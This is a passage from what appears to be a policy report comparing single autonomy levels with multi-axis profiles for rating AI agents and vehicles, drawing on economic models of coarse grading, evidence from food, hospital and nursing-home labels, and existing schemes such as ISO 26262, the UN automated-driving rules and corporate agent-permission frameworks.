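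If c is 0.4, a firm of quality 0.6 won't apply for an exact score, because it would get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 by applying and 0.4 by staying out. Under pass-fail grading it applies, because it gets 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 by applying and only 0.25 by staying out. Buyers then overestimate its quality by 0.15, which is a smaller error than the 0.2 by which they would underestimate it under exact scoring.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider a mixture they call honors grading. In one version for this example, firms between c and 2c get a plain pass, and firms above 2c get a published exact score.

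| Scheme | Firms applying, c = 0.4 | Expected squared error | Firms applying, c = 0.2 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 | 60% | 0.005 |
| Pass-fail at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Honors | 60% | 0.011 | 80% | 0.001 |

When applying is expensive, pass-fail grading leaves half as much error as exact scores. When applying is cheap, most firms apply anyway, and exact scores are much better than pass-fail. The two schemes do equally well when the application cost is about 0.31. Honors grading does better than both at either cost in the table, because it attracts middling firms without hiding anything about the best ones.

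Some of this holds for other distributions of quality. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying for a grade has a cost, the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honors grading, never exact grading. If high quality is common enough, then at some costs no firm would apply for an exact score, although many would apply for a pass.

That "never" is weaker than it sounds, though, because as the cost of applying falls towards zero, the best honors scheme gives exact scores to almost every firm and blurs only a few near the bottom. Neither of the winning schemes resembles a scale with five or six levels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen find a role for several coarse grades only when buyers already expect more of some firms than of others. For example, LEED, a certification scheme for the environmental impact of buildings, has four grades from Certified to Platinum. A Silver might be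 worth the trouble for a firm with a bad reputation but not for one with a good reputation.

Existing labels broadly fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or had more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels did. Five compulsory labels is a very small sample, and voluntary schemes might be coarse for other reasons, such as the cost of grading finely. But the American Energy Star label suggests that cost isn't the whole explanation, because this voluntary label omits a product's energy use even though an outside body has already measured it.

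The same trade-off can affect the people who supply ratings. Murphy (2025), in *Reviews or Ratings*, models a platform that learns about a product from its customers. A detailed review is more informative than a simple one but takes more effort, so fewer customers submit one. Simple reviews do worse when customers have similar tastes.

### What firms spend to move up a grade

Grades also affect what firms do to earn them. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies grades that people or firms must earn through effort, as students earn credentials. A higher grade has to take enough effort to deter weaker candidates, so each distinction near the bottom adds to the effort required of everyone above it. Merging the bottom tenth of an evenly spread quality into one category loses only 0.1% of the variance, but it reduces the effort required of the other 90%. Whitmeyer proves that when quality and payoffs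 vary smoothly, some merging at the bottom is always more efficient than certifying everyone exactly. Under further conditions, the best design gives the weakest a default label that requires no effort and everyone else an exact grade, which again differs greatly from a six-level scale.

The effort may be worthwhile if it improves the product. Vatter (2022), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, studied the quality scores of Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available to older Americans. Vatter found that a simple redesign would be worth 2.4 monthly premiums to consumers, and that more than half of the gain would come from better plans rather than better-informed choices. Well-designed scores could even do better than full information.

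### Whether autonomy fits these models

A government can often avoid the participation problem by making disclosure compulsory. If every firm in the worked example had to publish its exact score, buyers would make no errors. Harbaugh and Rasmusen therefore conclude that making compulsory labels coarser would hurt consumers. Their argument doesn't support a regulator that asks for a single level when it could demand a full profile.

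The driving levels don't fit the model well even where they are voluntary. Carmakers assign the level themselves, so no examiner is involved and there are no middling applicants to attract. Firms in the model also can't change their quality, but carmakers choose which level to build.

A more serious difficulty is that the model depends on a quality everyone wants more of, and autonomy isn't one. The firm at 0.6 applies for certification because buyers will take it for a 0.75. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal", since the principal loses control, although they allow an exception that depends on the system's efficacy. A hospital might want an agent that asks before it acts. That agent's developer gains nothing if a vague label makes it seem more autonomous to the hospital, and may lose the sale. When buyers want different levels, developers have good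 reason to report theirs exactly, and coarse grading would make certification less attractive to them.

Companies may also want different audiences to believe different things, as the contrast between Tesla's statements to its regulator and those on its website suggests. The firms in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model face a single audience and always want to look better to it. A company that wants its cars to look less autonomous to officials and more autonomous to customers might well welcome a vague label, but the label wouldn't inform either group.

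The research on effort is, if anything, a warning about autonomy scales. Whitmeyer assumes that everyone wants a higher grade, and the gains Vatter finds come largely from insurers improving their plans to earn one. If companies compete for a higher autonomy level, the cheapest way to reach one may be to remove a human check. The scale could then make products worse even if it informs buyers well.

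These models suit a quality like how reliably a system avoids serious accidents in its stated use, because almost every buyer wants more of it. Britain's authorisation of self-driving features is fairly close to the case they describe, because it is a voluntary pass-fail grade. If officials also published a safety score for each feature, a company whose car had barely passed might prefer to sell it as driver assistance and leave the customer responsible. But a published score would also give companies that had already passed a reason to keep improving. The argument for coarse grades could extend to voluntary autonomy certificates for AI agents, but only if each certificate stated the agent's autonomy level exactly and used the coarse grade for how safely the agent works at that level.

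## How well people use one grade compared with several

The economic models of coarse grading assume that buyers understand whatever a certifier publishes, however detailed. But defenders of a single level often think most people would find a profile too complex to use, even though they accept that it is more accurate. The worry is reasonable, since many drivers misread even the single driving level.

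Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows some people a level and others a profile of the same AI system or vehicle, then compares how good their decisions are. The closest work on AI is *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of labels that rate AI models on a color-coded scale. The interviewees made over 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, such as comparing models, but one warned that some factors are too complex for a label to cover. These opinions can't show which format people would use better.

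Better evidence comes from food, hospitals, nursing homes and restaurants, but the studies measure different outcomes, and a label can do well on any one of them and badly on the others. For example, a shopper may understand from the grades on two yoghurts which one is rated healthier. She may also buy a different yoghurt because of the grade. But that yoghurt might not be a better choice for her if she needs to avoid salt and the grade mostly reflects sugar.

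### Understanding the label

Two food labels differ in much the same way as a level and a profile. Nutri-Score, which France adopted in 2017, gives each food one colored grade from A to E. Britain's traffic-light label rates several nutrients separately as red, amber or green.

Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, surveyed 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of five labels, assigned at random. Reference Intakes, which gives only amounts and percentages, helped least. The odds of a larger improvement were 3.07 times as high with Nutri-Score as with Reference Intakes, and 1.77 times as high with traffic lights. Nutri-Score performed best in every country.

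This is good evidence for Nutri-Score but weaker evidence for single grades in general. Australia's Health Star Rating is also a single summary, but its figure was only 1.37, lower than the traffic lights' figure. The two best labels were the only ones that used color coding, so color may have mattered as much as the number of ratings. Two of the researchers, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, had helped develop Nutri-Score.

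The task also suited a single grade because people had to judge overall quality. If the researchers had asked them which pizza contained the least salt, the traffic lights would have shown the answer more directly.

People don't necessarily prefer the label they understand best. In the same survey, traffic-light labels received the most favourable ratings, as Talati, Egnell and colleagues (2019) reported in *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*. Consumers often ask for more information, according to Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*. But the interview study *How do healthcare consumers process and evaluate comparative healthcare information?* found that people called a lot of information important but seldom used it to decide. A survey asking people whether they would like a profile of an AI agent would therefore be weak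 evidence of whether they would use one.

### Less information about hospitals

*Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments with 303 working-age adults, who chose between hospitals and answered questions about the information they had seen.

In the first experiment, people who received less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better, and more of them chose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, people also made better choices when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate. In the third, people did better when higher numbers always meant better performance. Easier formats helped people with weak number skills the most.

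Only the first experiment supports removing information. The second suggests a profile can work if its designer makes the important rating stand out. None of the experiments compared a profile with a single overall grade, and the participants were a convenience sample rather than patients about to enter hospital.

A health insurance test comes closer to comparing one grade with several. People were 14% more likely to pick a high-value plan when they saw a cost summary instead of five detailed figures, according to the Healthcare Innovation interview *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*. Putting the quality rating beside the cost, rather than above it, had an effect of about the same size, so layout can matter as much as the amount of detail.

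However, *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information* concludes that cutting the amount of information will probably not, by itself, lead people to use it more effectively. It recommends paying more attention to consumers' skills.

Detail can also mislead people who do read it. *Evaluation of a new design solution for the visualisation* describes a chart that plots hospitals in a long row, each with its estimated performance and margin of error. The chart could show only whether each hospital was better than average, about average or worse, but users compared the hospitals' positions and read it as a ranking. A three-category grade would have given readers everything they could properly use from the chart.

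### What shoppers understood and what they bought

The best test of food labels in real shops is a French trial by Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. They randomly assigned 40 supermarkets to four labels, ten to each, and left another 20 without labels. Their staff put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, and the researchers analysed about 1.7 million purchases.

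Interviewers also asked shoppers in 20 of the stores to rank three foods by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers could consult the detailed panel on the back of each pack. During the trial, interviewers pointed them to the new label on the front, except in the unlabeled stores, where shoppers still used the back panel.

| Label | What it shows | Ranked correctly before | Ranked correctly during | Purchases of the healthiest third |
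|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade out of five | 56% | 89% | Up 14% |
| SENS | One grade out of four | 65% | 79% | No clear change |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Traffic lights for each nutrient | 61% | 28% | Up 8%, on weak evidence |
| Nutri-Repère | Single-color bars for each nutrient | 61% | 21% | No clear change |
| None | Back panel only | 55% | 52% | Comparison group |

The ranking results strongly favor single grades. A random ordering of three foods would be right one time in six, or 17%, so shoppers with the two detailed labels did only slightly better than chance.

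Complexity can't be the whole explanation, though, because shoppers did much better with the back panel, which is more detailed than any of the front labels. The two detailed front labels gave amounts per suggested portion, while the researchers scored foods by their content per 100 grams. A food with a small suggested portion could therefore look healthier than its score implied. Egnell and colleagues had found that traffic lights helped people, but their mock packs had no back panel that people could use instead.

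People's purchases didn't closely match how well they understood the labels. SENS helped people rank foods but had little effect on what they bought. Traffic lights made the rankings worse, yet purchases of healthier foods may have risen slightly. When Dubois and colleagues pooled the two single-grade labels and compared them with the two detailed ones, they found no significant difference in purchases. Nutri-Score's lead over traffic lights wasn't statistically significant either.

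Nutri-Score, the best label, improved the average nutritional quality of the labeled food people bought by only 2.5%, a result that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A laboratory study of the same labels had found effects about 17 times as large on average. In that study, every product carried a label, and participants had just shopped from the same catalogue without labels, so the labels were hard to miss. An experiment with autonomy labels on a computer screen would probably exaggerate their effect in the same way.

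### Stars for nursing homes

American nursing homes are a rare case where officials added a summary to measures that were already public. Medicare, the government health insurance scheme for older people, had published quality ratings since 2002, but they had little effect on people's choices. In December 2008 it began combining 12 measures into one rating of one to five stars.

Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky studied 16,147 nursing homes and about 2.3 million admissions from 2005 to 2010. According to Penn LDI's *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings* (2016), one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share after summary ratings were published, and five-star homes gained 6.4%. In a local market of constant size, a one-star home with 100 admissions a year would have dropped to about 92. Homes with two, three or four stars saw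 little change.

The researchers adjusted for factors such as distance and bed availability. But every home received its stars at the same time, leaving no unrated homes for comparison, so some other change around 2008 might explain part of the shift.

In *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares homes just above and just below the score needed for another star. Homes that gained the star had more new admissions over the next six months, though the size of the effect depended on how many stars they already had.

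Homes just above and just below a threshold are almost equally good, so this result suggests that the star rating itself influenced people. It also means some families chose between nearly identical homes because of a rounding difference. A more detailed score would have shown them how similar the homes were.

The nursing home studies are the best evidence that a summary can change real decisions when separate measures have failed to. Medicare kept the separate measures on the same website, so the studies compared the measures alone with the measures plus a summary. They therefore don't support replacing the measures.

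### Restaurant grades

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the most celebrated example of a simple public rating. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding about illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

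Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result and then extended the data from five years to 26. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before grading began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". The effect of the grades disappeared once they corrected the method.

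Jin and Leslie disputed this, and *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) defended the reanalysis. The result from the neighbouring counties is hard to dismiss. But the reanalysis did not challenge two of the original findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Research in New York has linked letter grades to a fall of about 5% a year in salmonella cases.

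Daniel Ho had earlier found problems with the grades themselves. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found grade inflation in San Diego. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable, and grading distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. Diners who understand that A is better than B can therefore still learn little about a kitchen from its grade.

These studies compare one grade with no public grade, so they can't show that separate ratings for, say, pests and food storage would have worked better. Inconsistent inspectors would make separate ratings unreliable too. But the studies weaken the common argument that simple ratings have already been shown to work in public health.

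### Choosing better for one's own needs

To judge whether people choose well, researchers need a measure of what is good for them, and their choice of measure can determine which label performs best. The French supermarket trial scored foods with a British nutrition formula, and Nutri-Score is adapted from that formula. A label will tend to look effective when researchers score the results with the formula it is based on.

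Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Relative Effectiveness*, compared the labels on more than one measure. In the trial, 154 shoppers in Singapore used an online shop with over 4,000 products. Each was to do three weekly shops in random order, one with Nutri-Score, one with traffic lights and one with neither. They had up to a one-in-three chance of having to pay for what they chose, which gave them a reason to shop normally.

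| Change compared with no front label | Nutri-Score | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent diet index, out of 90 | Up 1.09 | Up 1.16 |
| Average Nutri-Score, out of 5 | Up 0.33 | No clear change |
| Calories per serving | No clear change | Down about 20 |
| Sugar in drinks, per order | No clear change | Down about 67 g |

Nutri-Score, which gives a single grade, and traffic lights, which give several, did equally well on the independent index. Nutri-Score did better on its own scale, and traffic lights did better for people trying to cut calories. The researchers had expected the single grade to do better overall because it was simpler. They tested many secondary outcomes, so one or two of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

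*An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation*, a critical review, reports that Nutri-Score's creators ran three further trials, with students, people on low incomes and heart patients. The food participants chose with Nutri-Score did not score significantly better on the British nutrition formula than food chosen with no label, although it scored better than food chosen with the Reference Intakes label.

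Governments have chosen different kinds of food label. Chile requires a warning when a particular nutrient exceeds a healthy amount. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a compulsory box on the front of packs that would rate saturated fat, sodium and added sugars separately as low, medium or high. Singapore chose a single compulsory grade for drinks, from A to D, as Shin, Puri and Finkelstein (2023) explain in *A randomized trial to evaluate the impact of Singapore’s forthcoming Nutri-grade*. That grade covers only sugar and saturated fat, so it combines fewer factors than Nutri-Score does.

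The weights inside a summary matter even more for nursing homes. Medicare has expert panels decide how much each measure counts. For *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star Rankings*, Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 4,310 people, mostly relatives of residents. They asked how much further respondents would travel to visit someone in a home with, for example, fewer pressure sores. They used the answers to weight seven measures, then rated 10,676 homes on those measures using both Medicare's weights and their own.

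The two versions gave about 42% of homes the same overall star rating, compared with about 22% expected by chance. For 83% of homes, the ratings were within one star of each other. That is fairly good agreement for someone who only wants to avoid the worst homes, but the ratings for about one home in six differed by at least two stars. In earlier work by the same group, the choices of people who could build their own summary matched the official star ratings only a third of the time.

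This doesn't prove that people chose better with their own weights. Experts may know more about which measures predict good care, and the interview study on healthcare information found that people's priorities changed as they talked. Still, a family that cares most about pain relief can use a separate rating for it, while the overall star rating may lead them to a different choice.

Even a narrower rating can hide differences. Medicare's health inspection rating for nursing homes combines routine surveys with complaint investigations into one star score. Peterson and Bowblis (2023) compared the two for 15,499 homes in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* and found differences that the combined score didn't seem to reflect.

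### Why autonomy is harder to grade for the public

Almost everyone wants healthier food and better nursing care, so a person in a hurry can pick the highest grade and do reasonably well. Picking the highest grade doesn't work for autonomy, because buyers want different levels for different tasks. The habit of reading higher numbers as better, which helped people in the hospital experiments, could even mislead them when they compare autonomy levels.

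A grade for one property doesn't always distort beliefs about others. According to Boston University's *When Is More Information Actually Helpful?*, Nutri-Score helped people identify healthier food without making them think it was less tasty, more expensive or less filling. But Nutri-Score is explicitly about nutrition, whereas people may expect a high autonomy level to imply skill or safety.

Whether a profile of several grades helps more people choose well than a single autonomy level depends on how many of them read it. Suppose each buyer chooses between two agents, only one of which suits the job. When buyers are given a level, all of them read it and 70% choose the right agent. When they are given a profile, those who work through it always choose correctly, while the rest guess and are right half the time. If a share r of buyers reads the profile, the share who choose correctly is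 r + 0.5(1 − r), which exceeds 70% once r is above 40%.

Whether a level or a profile works better depends mostly on how well the level predicts suitability. The mailbox agent and the money agent are both L4, so a buyer who uses the level to choose between them does no better than guessing, and the profile is more useful if anyone reads it. But a badly designed profile might confuse people, as the detailed labels seem to have done in France. If buyers who don't work through the profile choose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 70% for those using the level, the profile gives better results only when more than half of buyers read it properly.

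In this example, publishing both the level and the profile would work at least as well as publishing the level alone, because people who skip the profile could still use the level. This assumes that seeing the level doesn't lead people to skip the profile. The nursing home studies can't show whether it does, because they measured which homes people went to rather than which ratings they read.

A useful experiment would give participants a job to fill and several agents to choose from. It would randomly assign each participant to see the agents' levels, their profiles or both, and count how many picked an agent that suited the job. Asking participants to rank the agents by autonomy would almost certainly favor the level, because it would mostly test whether they could read a number.

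### Experts and other buyers

A shopper may spend a few seconds on a packet of biscuits, while a company choosing an agent to handle its invoices can spend weeks and employ someone who knows what each axis means. The hospital experiments found that simplification helped people with weak number skills most, so specialists probably gain less from it.

Some specialists want more detail than a level provides. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, propose classifying automated vehicles by SAE level, operational design domain and technical maturity together. They argue that this would distinguish vehicles more clearly in discussions, research and regulation. Their proposal shows that some engineers want more detail, but not how well engineers use it, and the healthcare interviews are a reason not to assume that one implies the other. Still, three ratings are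 hardly too many for someone whose job is to compare vehicles.

The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* didn't agree on who the AI labels were for, but they liked the idea of setting the weights themselves. One imagined entering a manager's priorities on a website and getting the resulting label.

A company could do the same for agents. A specialist would set the weights for each job, and other employees would see only whether an agent was approved for it. They would not need a profile or an autonomy level.

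## Whether regulators and companies can govern by profile

A specialist can assess one agent for one job without much trouble, but a regulator has to assess thousands of products, treat similar ones alike, and defend the results to companies that dislike them. Defenders of single levels argue that profiles are too complex for this. They say reviewers would have more to rate and more possible combinations of ratings to deal with, and officials often couldn't tell which of two profiles was higher. They also argue that a rule needs a defined point at which it applies, which a set of separate ratings doesn't provide.

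### Counting and ranking profiles

Four axes with five grades each allow 625 profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four axes have six grades each, which allows 1,296. Lawmakers can write requirements for each of five levels, but not for each of 625 profiles.

Regulators and companies can write rules that refer to individual grades, so they don't need a rule for each profile. Suppose a law requires a licence for any agent with an autonomy grade of 5 or an efficacy grade of 4 or more. This rule covers 325 of the 625 profiles, and an official can apply it by checking two grades. The number of profiles doesn't make them impractical, since even a form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and people regularly fill in longer forms.

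The number of thresholds is a better measure of the difficulty, because somebody has to choose and defend each one, and each gives companies another line to stay just below. Conditions that combine two dimensions are harder still. A lawmaker who thinks autonomy is dangerous only in an agent that can do serious damage must decide how much autonomy makes up for how much capacity for damage, and ordinal grades can't settle that. A single level raises the same question, which whoever wrote the level definitions either answered already or ignored.

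Profiles are hard to rank. Suppose the grades on each of four axes are evenly spread and unrelated to the grades on the others. One agent then has a 60% chance of scoring at least as high as another on a given axis, and a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of doing so on all four. Counting both directions, and identical profiles only once, about 26% of pairs can be ranked or tie. In the other 74%, each agent scores higher on at least one axis. With two axes, 68% of pairs can be ranked or tie. Real axes probably rise together to some extent, which would raise both the 26% and the 68%.

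An inspectorate that oversees 1,000 agents but has time for only 50 visits needs to rank them, and profiles don't provide a ranking. It would have to set its own priority, such as visiting agents that make irreversible changes first. A licensing office doesn't need a ranking, because it checks each agent against a condition rather than against other agents.

### An early profile that ended in a number

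The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced these problems with robots in 2003, when it brought together government agencies and contractors to write Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. The group held that a statement about a robot's autonomy means little unless it also describes the robot's circumstances, and it chose three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and the robot's independence from people.

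Each axis had several measures. Reviewers could judge independence, for example, by how often an operator stepped in and how much work each intervention took. A robot that crossed a flat field alone would get a different profile from one that searched rubble with occasional help, and the same robot's profile would change from mission to mission.

The group also wanted a single overall score. Reviewers would score the measures and take a weighted average, and a summary version ran from 0 (remote control) to 10 (full autonomy in the hardest missions and environments). The weights were largely up to the user, so two buyers could follow the framework faithfully and still give the same robot different scores. Averaging also brought back the problem of treating ordinal grades as if their steps were equal.

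ALFUS had some influence on how people talked about robots. NIST published volumes of terminology and models, researchers adapted the axes, and SAE later issued a terminology document based on the framework. Purchases, licences or laws that depended on an ALFUS score are much harder to find. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Defense Department abandon levels of autonomy because they drew attention to the machine when designers needed to think about how people and machines would work together.

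The effort of scoring so many measures may well have put people off ALFUS, and defenders of simple levels could treat that as a warning. But ALFUS is one case, and unlike J3016, it was not adopted by a regulator for a whole industry. The Defense Science Board also objected to levels, which is a problem for anyone who thinks ALFUS should have had fewer axes.

### A safety case in place of a level

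The biggest recent attempt to regulate with complex rules comes from the United Nations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, with support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The regulation has two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Under one treaty, each country decides how to bring the Global Technical Regulation into its own law. Under the other, countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and their version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that Regulation No. 185 would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members objected within six months.

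NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the six parts of the draft global text: driving, how the system interacts with its user, the manufacturer's safety management system, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for keeping a product safe from development onwards, and auditors check it.

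The scheme centres on a safety case, which must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, a page on a vehicle-rules tracking site.

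These requirements do not appear to use J3016's level numbers. They apply to systems that can continuously perform the entire dynamic driving task, which is the criterion J3016 uses to separate Level 3 from Level 2, but they then sort features into only two classes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user who can resume control when asked, and an ADSF-2 feature does not.

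ADSF-1 resembles Level 3 but is stricter, because the car has to bring itself to a safe and controlled state if the user doesn't respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, adds that after features in both classes leave their operational design domain, they must aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules. A Level 3 feature that depended on its user to reach a safe stop could meet J3016's definition and still fail the UN's test. The British Law Commissions divided Level 3 in much the same place.

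A separate UN regulation covers driver assistance. Under the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself. Together the two regulations make three categories, again matching the Law Commissions' conclusion.

The numbered levels are still part of the discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists an item called "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda for the UN working group's meeting in The Hague, which starts on 7 December 2026. This suggests that a new edition of the standard is out or will be soon.

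A safety case is an argument about one system. Unlike a multi-axis profile, it has no grades, so reviewers can't rank two of them. The UN rules therefore don't show that officials can govern by graded axes. But they are evidence that governments can agree on something more complicated than a level, since a safety case takes much more work to review than four grades would.

However, agreeing on a text is easier than applying it, and there is little practice to judge so far. In September 2026, British officials pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, according to working papers on GlobalAutoRegs. The forum has set up a workshop where countries can compare interpretations. A list of items that the original texts didn't address, also on GlobalAutoRegs, includes a standard way to describe operational design domains.

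Even the definition of a road user caused difficulty. An expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to it, and other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. Detailed rules raise many questions like this that someone has to work through.

An approval authority must still reduce a long safety case to a yes-or-no decision, as under the British scheme.

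### Short labels with a record behind them

Several schemes try to keep a short label without losing the detail. The simplest is SAE International's pairing of a level with an operational design domain. The level is one digit, but a proper description of the domain could run to many pages. Domains often can't be ranked, since one feature might handle rain on motorways and another dry city streets. Officials can cope with this because they approve each feature for its own conditions and never have to rank them.

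Car engineers compress their ratings further under ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing harm from faults in a vehicle's electronics. They consider each hazard that a fault could cause, such as steering that locks at speed, and rate it on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) from E1 to E4, and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm) from C1 to C3. A table turns the three ratings into one letter, from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. This is the row for the most severe and most common situations:

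| Severity and exposure | C1, simple to control | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, life-threatening or fatal; E4, high exposure | B | C | D |

The three scales allow 36 combinations. One gets a D, three get a C, six a B and eight an A, and the other 18 need no letter. Engineers don't have to memorise the table, because the letter depends only on the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 gives a D, and each point less lowers the letter by one step.

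Adding ordinal ratings is usually a mistake, but it is partly justified for exposure and controllability, though not for severity. When engineers judge exposure by time, E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. The controllability classes are similar, with boundaries at about 1% and 10% of people failing to avoid harm. Each step is therefore roughly a factor of ten, so adding steps approximates multiplying probabilities.

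The letter determines how rigorous the development work must be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, lists ISO 26262 among the standards that manufacturers already meet. So a large industry routinely rates things on several axes. But its raters are trained engineers, and each letter describes the risk from only one malfunction. A car has many of these letters and no overall rating.

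Another compromise is to use two numbers. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. They compare this with employment, where a person may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first.

| Step | What the agent can do | What it may do |
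|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when called | Carries out a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Carries out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and finishes open-ended work from a goal | Works towards a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
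| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating caps the permission. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. Because of the cap, the two scales allow 15 combinations instead of 25.

Zheng and colleagues argue that having few levels makes a scheme easier to use. Lawyers, risk managers and engineers review agents together, and Zheng and colleagues fear that these reviewers would apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. The permission levels have nicknames such as "eyes on" and "mind off" to help development teams. Zheng and colleagues report that five levels have proved practical at ExxonMobil, though other organisations may want more or fewer.

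The main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It sends one agent to locate the gaps, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to run the repair. That planning makes it a 4 for capability, but the company lets it operate only at 3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is a 3 for capability but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well.

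A single autonomy level would have recorded what the agent was allowed to do without showing what it was capable of. With both on record, a manager can see how much freedom the company is withholding, and the company can relax or tighten the permission without assessing the agent again.

The scheme still has gaps. Zheng and colleagues describe the data repairs as reversible but also warn that they can lower data quality silently, in which case nobody would know to reverse them. Each permission level also combines supervision with the scope of the work, which ranges from a local task at the lowest level to a whole organisation at the highest. A spam filter recognises patterns, so it rates a 1 for capability, and the cap would require a person to call it each time. Real spam filters run unattended all day, and few people worry about it. The two examples show how reviewers reason but include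 no count of errors prevented or hours spent.

Hospitals have a further reason to avoid giving each product a single level. The same software might suggest a diagnosis, prepare a prescription and send appointment reminders, and a doctor would want to supervise these tasks very differently. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, therefore assign a level to each pairing of task and action within a particular workflow. Their levels run from A0 (information) through A1 (advice) to A4 (systems that manage care adaptively).

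The important boundaries are in the middle of the scale. At A2, the software prepares an executable order, but a clinician must authorise it for that patient. At A3, the software can act within set limits without such approval. Each level comes with a record of permissions and operating conditions, and a safety case that ties the software's authority to evidence from where it runs. A product that performs 30 kinds of action might need 30 ratings, though most would be quick. Liu and Liu also want controls to be proportionate, and they stress that it may be right for an action to stay at A1 or A2.

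Anyone moving between these two schemes would have to be careful, because at ExxonMobil "A2" means advice only, while in the clinical scheme it covers an order that is ready to go once a doctor approves it.

### A level that hardly affects the result

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses an autonomy level as one input to a risk tier. Its twelve dimensions include reversibility, data sensitivity, how many systems an agent can reach and how long it keeps information. Reviewers also choose one of the five user-role levels that Feng and colleagues defined. The result is a low, medium or high tier, each with its own controls, from basic documentation and audit logs for the low tier to outside validation for the high tier.

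An agent is in the high tier if it has any score of 3 or an autonomy level of L5. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in the medium tier, and scoring 1 on everything puts it in the low tier. These rules cover every case, so the average score never changes the tier, even though the framework presents it as the way to separate medium from low.

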